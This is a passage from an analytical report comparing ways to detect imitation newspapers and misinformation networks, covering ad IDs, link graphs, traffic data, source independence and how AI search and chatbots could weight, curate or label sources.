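Advertising accounts give stronger evidence of a common owner because they show where money goes. A site that uses Google's advertising or visitor statistics services has an account number in its code. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022) used these numbers to find sites run by the same organization, even when they belonged to different subsidiaries of one company. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) applied the method to news sites and treated the evidence as stronger when sites shared more numbers. For example, it connected a site that promoted unproven cancer remedies with one that spread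 false claims about vaccines, both owned by the same married couple.

In that study, 325 of 710 fake-news sites (46 per cent) had no account number to trace, compared with 172 of 1,197 real news sites (14 per cent). A site funded by political committees does not need ads, and one that wants ads can open separate accounts or use a company other than Google.

A shared number can also be misleading. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) found 14 sites with the same Google number, including the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RIA Novosti. Owners of unrelated sites sometimes pool their advertising space, advertising companies pool their clients' space, and a dishonest operator can copy another site's number. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) traced one number, shared by 28 misinformation sites, to the advertising company 33Across. A small newspaper that sells its space through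 such a company could therefore appear to belong to a propaganda network.

### Links from other sites

Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, predicted a site's reliability from the sites that link to it and the sites it links to. Their method ignores the site's text, so it can work in any language and AI rewriting does not affect it. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set of 137 sites. No single feature explains that score. For instance, the share of a site's incoming links from American universities had a correlation of only 0.09 with reliability.

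The researchers left out sites with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, partly to remove dead sites. That excluded about 13 per cent of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates for reliability, and it would probably exclude many small-town papers. We can therefore learn little from the good results about the sites that imitation newspapers most resemble. New sites are even harder to judge because, as Eldifrawi and colleagues point out, link-based methods have no data to use when a site has no connections. This applies equally to a new front and a new honest paper.

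Operators can manufacture links through *link schemes*, groups of sites that exist mainly to raise other sites' search rankings by linking to them. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) proposes identifying these schemes by their heavy linking to known unreliable sites, then stopping them from affecting the rankings of news sites. This removes an unfair advantage without directly penalising sites that have few links, but it does not address genuine links that an operator acquired by buying a real newspaper.

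Combining links with other evidence seems to work better than using links alone. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built monthly maps of more than 40 million websites and a billion links, along with text from the sites. A model that used links, text and changes over time predicted expert ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 with an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.162 for an earlier approach. In a second test, which sorted sites as credible or not, accuracy rose from 56 to 85 per cent. But most of the examples in that test were phishing sites, which steal passwords, and only 4,818 came from lists about misinformation.

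### Age, popularity and past fact-checks

*CRED-1*, a list of low-credibility domains, shows that some site records are weak evidence of reliability. The median domain on the list is 14 years old, so age does not guarantee honesty. Only 26 per cent of the domains are among the million most popular websites. Fact-checkers had reviewed claims from 67 of the listed domains, or 2.5 per cent, so even sites with a poor reputation usually have no fact-checks against them.

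The list's scoring formula combines these records with a site's category and an earlier credibility score. A domain's age adds up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, reaching that maximum at 20 years, so a listed site on a purchased 20-year-old domain would score up to 0.05 higher than one on a new domain. The category matters far more, with a weight of at least 0.5. A site that publishes "some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading content" starts at 0.5 in this part of the formula, while a fake-news site starts at 0. Half the list is in this mixed category, so accurate filler could raise a listed site's score much more than an old domain would.

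The list itself poses little danger to a small newspaper, because it contains only sites with known problems. Its compilers advise treating any other site as unknown. A search company could still harm the newspaper by treating "unknown" as "unreliable".

An old domain makes other signals even less reliable. A buyer such as Metric Media can acquire a real newspaper's archive along with its name and links, so a rater who samples the archive would mostly be judging the previous owner's work.

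Giving recent articles more weight helps, but only partly. In tests of factual ratings by Eldifrawi and colleagues, such weights raised accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. But suppose a newspaper published 1,000 articles a year for ten years, then changed hands and published another 1,000 in its first year under the new owner. The new owner's articles would make up 9 per cent of the archive, or 33 per cent with the time weights used in those tests. The previous owner would still supply two-thirds of the evidence. It would be safer to start a new record whenever a site changes hands, though somebody would have to notice the sale.

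Operators can also escape a bad record by changing their site's web address. The founders of YourNewsWire, which many fact-checkers had identified as a source of misinformation, renamed it NewsPunch in 2019 and moved it to a new domain. Carragher and colleagues found that more than half the domains on unmaintained lists from 2017 to 2019 were dead.

### Where a site's visitors come from

Pereira and colleagues looked at which sites people visit immediately before and after a page, a signal that operators have much less control over. Using records from Microsoft's Edge browser, they measured how much of each site's traffic came from or went to search engines, social media, reliable news sites and known misinformation sites. Traffic to and from misinformation sites was by far the most useful measure. Adding registration and hosting information did not improve the results.

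Their data covered about 350 million domains. Running the classifier on all of them would have flagged about 800,000, far too many for people to check, so the researchers ran it only on sites that shared traffic directly with known misinformation sites, about 32,000 in a typical month. It flagged 915 of these in October. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged sites over three months and agreed with 78 per cent of the decisions, compared with the 5 per cent reported for the earlier registration method.

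The 78 per cent figure may not apply to mixed-content sites. Reviewers looked at five articles from each section of a site and counted the site as misinformation if at least three of the five from any section were false, conspiratorial or misleading. If the invented site put all its Whitlock stories in one section, it would fail. If it scattered them among the petrol prices, it would almost certainly pass, and a correct warning from the classifier would count as a mistake.

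The method also left out sites with fewer than 3,000 visits a month. This protects small newspapers from false accusations but also misses small imitations. An operator might make a site's traffic look more ordinary by buying Facebook advertisements, which can bring in readers who have never visited a misinformation site. The operator would find it harder to change the habits of readers who already move between misinformation sites. Few outsiders could check the results, because companies such as Microsoft hold the data.

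### Scoring a site by subject

If each site had a separate score for each subject, accurate petrol prices would not make its story about Whitlock seem more reliable. The nearest working example comes from Hanley and colleagues, who measured each site's attitude to a subject instead of its accuracy. For a subject such as Ukraine, they subtracted the percentage of a site's articles against it from the percentage in favour. They calculated this directly only for sites with at least 250 articles on the subject, and estimated it for the others from what each site had published about thousands of other people, places and organisations.

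On Ukraine, reliable sites averaged 0.36 standard deviations above the overall mean, and unreliable sites averaged 0.87 below it. The same technique classified 88 per cent of the 338 Metric Media sites as right-leaning, although they rarely named Republicans or Democrats.

Judging a site's reliability by its attitudes is risky, however, because a truthful newspaper can oppose a government's policy on Ukraine or vaccines. When the researchers used attitudes alone to predict whether a site was unreliable, they were right 86 per cent of the time. Calling every site reliable would have been right about 75 per cent of the time, since only about a quarter were unreliable. Predictions based on attitudes could easily misclassify a conservative local paper with good standards.

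The method would not help with Whitlock. It covered the 5,000 names and subjects that appeared most often in the data, which would not include a council candidate, and 20 articles are far fewer than 250. For subjects that appear rarely, someone has to check the claims directly.

### Counting independent sources

Sister sites that repeat one operator's story should count as a single source, but a rater often cannot be sure who copied whom. Suppose three sites agree, and each would normally multiply the support for its answer by 40. If past copying suggests a 90 per cent chance that the second and third sites each copied the first, a rater can discount them by raising their factors to the power of 0.1, the chance that each reported independently. The second and third sites then multiply the support by only about 1.4 each, and all three together multiply it by about 84 instead of 64,000.

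The two studies of copying suggest how to estimate that chance. Horne and Gruppi's comparison of wording catches templates and reprinted stories well, but it would miss rewritten ones. The comparison of meaning by Hanley and colleagues should catch many rewritten stories, but it also groups stories by honest reporters who independently covered the same event, such as a council meeting. Two sites that publish the same obscure stories week after week are much more suspicious than two that match once. Both methods also depend on publication dates, which an operator can falsify, so a crawler should record when it first saw each page.

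Discounting copies does little harm to small newspapers. A paper that reprints an Associated Press story adds no new evidence for it, but the reprint does not count against the paper either. Scoops are a bigger problem. If a local reporter is the first to reveal that a councillor has taken bribes, no other source will confirm it at first, so an AI system that required confirmation would leave out what may be the paper's most important story. It would be fairer to include the claim and say that it comes from only one source.

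The most useful confirmation comes from places where the operator cannot publish, such as the government sites in Mochizuki and Noguchi's high-barrier group. For Whitlock, that would mean the council's minutes or accounts, if they cover the same matter.

### Giving reliable sources more weight in search

A retrieval ranker could multiply each page's relevance by an estimate of its reliability. Suppose a false article about Whitlock scores 0.9 for relevance and the council minutes score 0.6. If the ranker uses the invented site's pooled reliability of 0.98, the article scores 0.88 and ranks above the minutes, which would score only 0.6 even with perfect reliability. If it uses the site's reliability on Whitlock, 0.05, the article scores 0.045 and ranks far below the minutes. Weighting by reliability could make the problem worse if the estimate comes mostly from filler.

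Mochizuki and Noguchi describe two existing methods. AuthGR scores each page's authority using its text and a screenshot, including the quality of the layout and the amount of advertising. A site with a good newspaper template could score well on layout. TrustRAG tries to remove malicious documents by grouping the retrieved documents and comparing them with the model's existing knowledge. That might work for a false claim about a president, but a model probably has no information about Whitlock.

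An AI system could also weight pages by how hard it is to publish on the site. This would affect Gemini more than GPT-5, which almost never cited easily created sources in Mochizuki and Noguchi's test. But a one-person local news site is also easy to create, so this rule would rank an honest local reporter's site the same as an imitation newspaper.

### A curated collection or the open web

A stricter approach is to let a chatbot read only approved sources. Einarsson and colleagues compared this with open search in their study of Iceland's referendum. One version answered from about 670 articles on the European Union that experts had written between 2011 and 2013. The other searched the web. Both received the same 287 questions, and five reviewers assessed 449 of the answers.

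| Reviewers' judgment | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among those that answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The middle row is an unfair comparison, because reviewers could flag curated articles only as out of date but could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The last row should also carry less weight than the first, because the two versions succeeded on different questions.

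In 87 per cent of the cases where the curated version failed to answer, it replied, in effect, that its material was insufficient. For a question about Whitlock, that would be much better than a confident answer from the invented site. But the service would give the same reply if an honest new local site outside the collection had investigated Whitlock thoroughly.

Asking a model to prefer certain sources gives much weaker control. In the study, a list of trusted domains had only a small effect. Other details of the set-up can matter a lot. The model didn't cite Iceland's public broadcaster in the main study's web answers, but in a test with the same questions a few days apart and a different citation format, it cited the broadcaster 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. Developers therefore need to check what the finished system cites, whatever instructions they give it.

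The main objection to lists of approved sources is that they give editorial power to whoever maintains them. Einarsson and colleagues consider this especially uncomfortable for a public body and question whether an AI company should decide which sources deserve trust. Established outlets would also benefit most, because they already have the reputation and history that earn approval. Judging sites by links, age or popularity creates the same bias.

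Supporters of curation can reply that every search system already chooses among sources, usually by rules that nobody outside the company can see. People could at least challenge a published list with stated criteria and a right of appeal. This is a fair point, but it does not help a newspaper that opens six weeks before an election and is still waiting for approval. Curation seems best suited to services with a narrow subject, such as the Icelandic one, where experts can keep the collection up to date.

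### Showing who owns a source

A gentler option is to keep the open web and tell readers more about it. Einarsson and colleagues favour showing readers which sources an answer uses and why, with any trust labels coming from independent experts instead of the institution that gives the answer. They do not propose ownership labels, but these would be a natural extension. For example, a chatbot that links to The Alaska Independent could state that the site belongs to a Democratic-leaning network. Chatbots almost never did this in NewsGuard's midterm audit.

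The case for ownership labels is strongest when a story is accurate but slanted, because a fact-check would not help the reader but knowing who paid for the story might. A label also leaves the source available, so wrongly labeling an honest newspaper does less harm than wrongly removing it from every answer.

Labels could still favour established outlets. Reporters and rating companies have already looked into large newspapers, while a small site might be labelled "owner unknown" for years. Some honest publishers have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as threats from a government. People will also disagree about which backers count as partisan, as the political fight over NewsGuard's ratings shows.

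A small newspaper that doesn't name its owner can usually fix that for free, but a front would lose its disguise by doing so. A site's label could also give facts, such as the owner's name and largest known funders, and leave readers to decide what is partisan. If nobody has investigated a site, the label should state that and not lower the site's ranking.

However, a front can name an owner that reveals little about its backers, as Metric Media's sites do, so labels would have to draw on company registers, tax filings and election spending records as well as the site's own "About us" page. Operators can still hide behind shell companies, but that takes more effort than writing a false description, and lying in official filings can be a crime.

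Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how these remedies affect what users trust. They also suggest letting people choose which sites a chatbot may use, although few of the main chatbots offer this. Someone asking about a town council for the first time might not know which sites to choose.

### The signals compared

The ratings in this table are judgments drawn from the evidence above, since no study has tested all these signals on the same sites.

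| Signal | What it can catch | Cost of faking or avoiding it | Risk to a small genuine newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Templated filler | Very low, with AI rewriting | Moderate: about one article in nine misclassified |
| Stories shared between sites | Large networks | High, because each site needs its own stories | Low, if somebody then checks ownership |
| Shared servers and registrations | Large networks | Low to moderate | High, if used alone |
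| Shared advertising accounts | Common owners of sites that carry advertising | Low: separate accounts, or no advertising | Moderate: unrelated sites can share a number |
| Links from other sites | Isolated sites and those linked to unreliable ones | Moderate: buying an established site brings real links | High, especially for new papers |
| Domain age and popularity | New or little-visited sites | Low to moderate: age comes with an old domain | High, if "new" or "small" counts as unreliable |
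| Past fact-checks | Notorious sites | None for most sites, which have no record | Low |
| Browser traffic | Sites that share visitors with known misinformation sites | High, though advertising can bring in other visitors | Low: the method leaves out the smallest sites |
| Scores for each subject | Slant or falsehood on widely covered subjects | Moderate: dull, accurate items can dilute the score | Moderate, if an unpopular opinion counts as unreliable |
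| Independent confirmation | Claims that only one operator makes | High, if copies do not count | Moderate: a scoop has no confirmation at first |
| Curated sources | Any site nobody has approved | High, unless an approved site changes hands | Very high: the paper is absent until approved |
| Ownership from outside records | Hidden backing, even when every story is accurate | Moderate: shell companies can obscure it | Low, if "unknown" carries no penalty |
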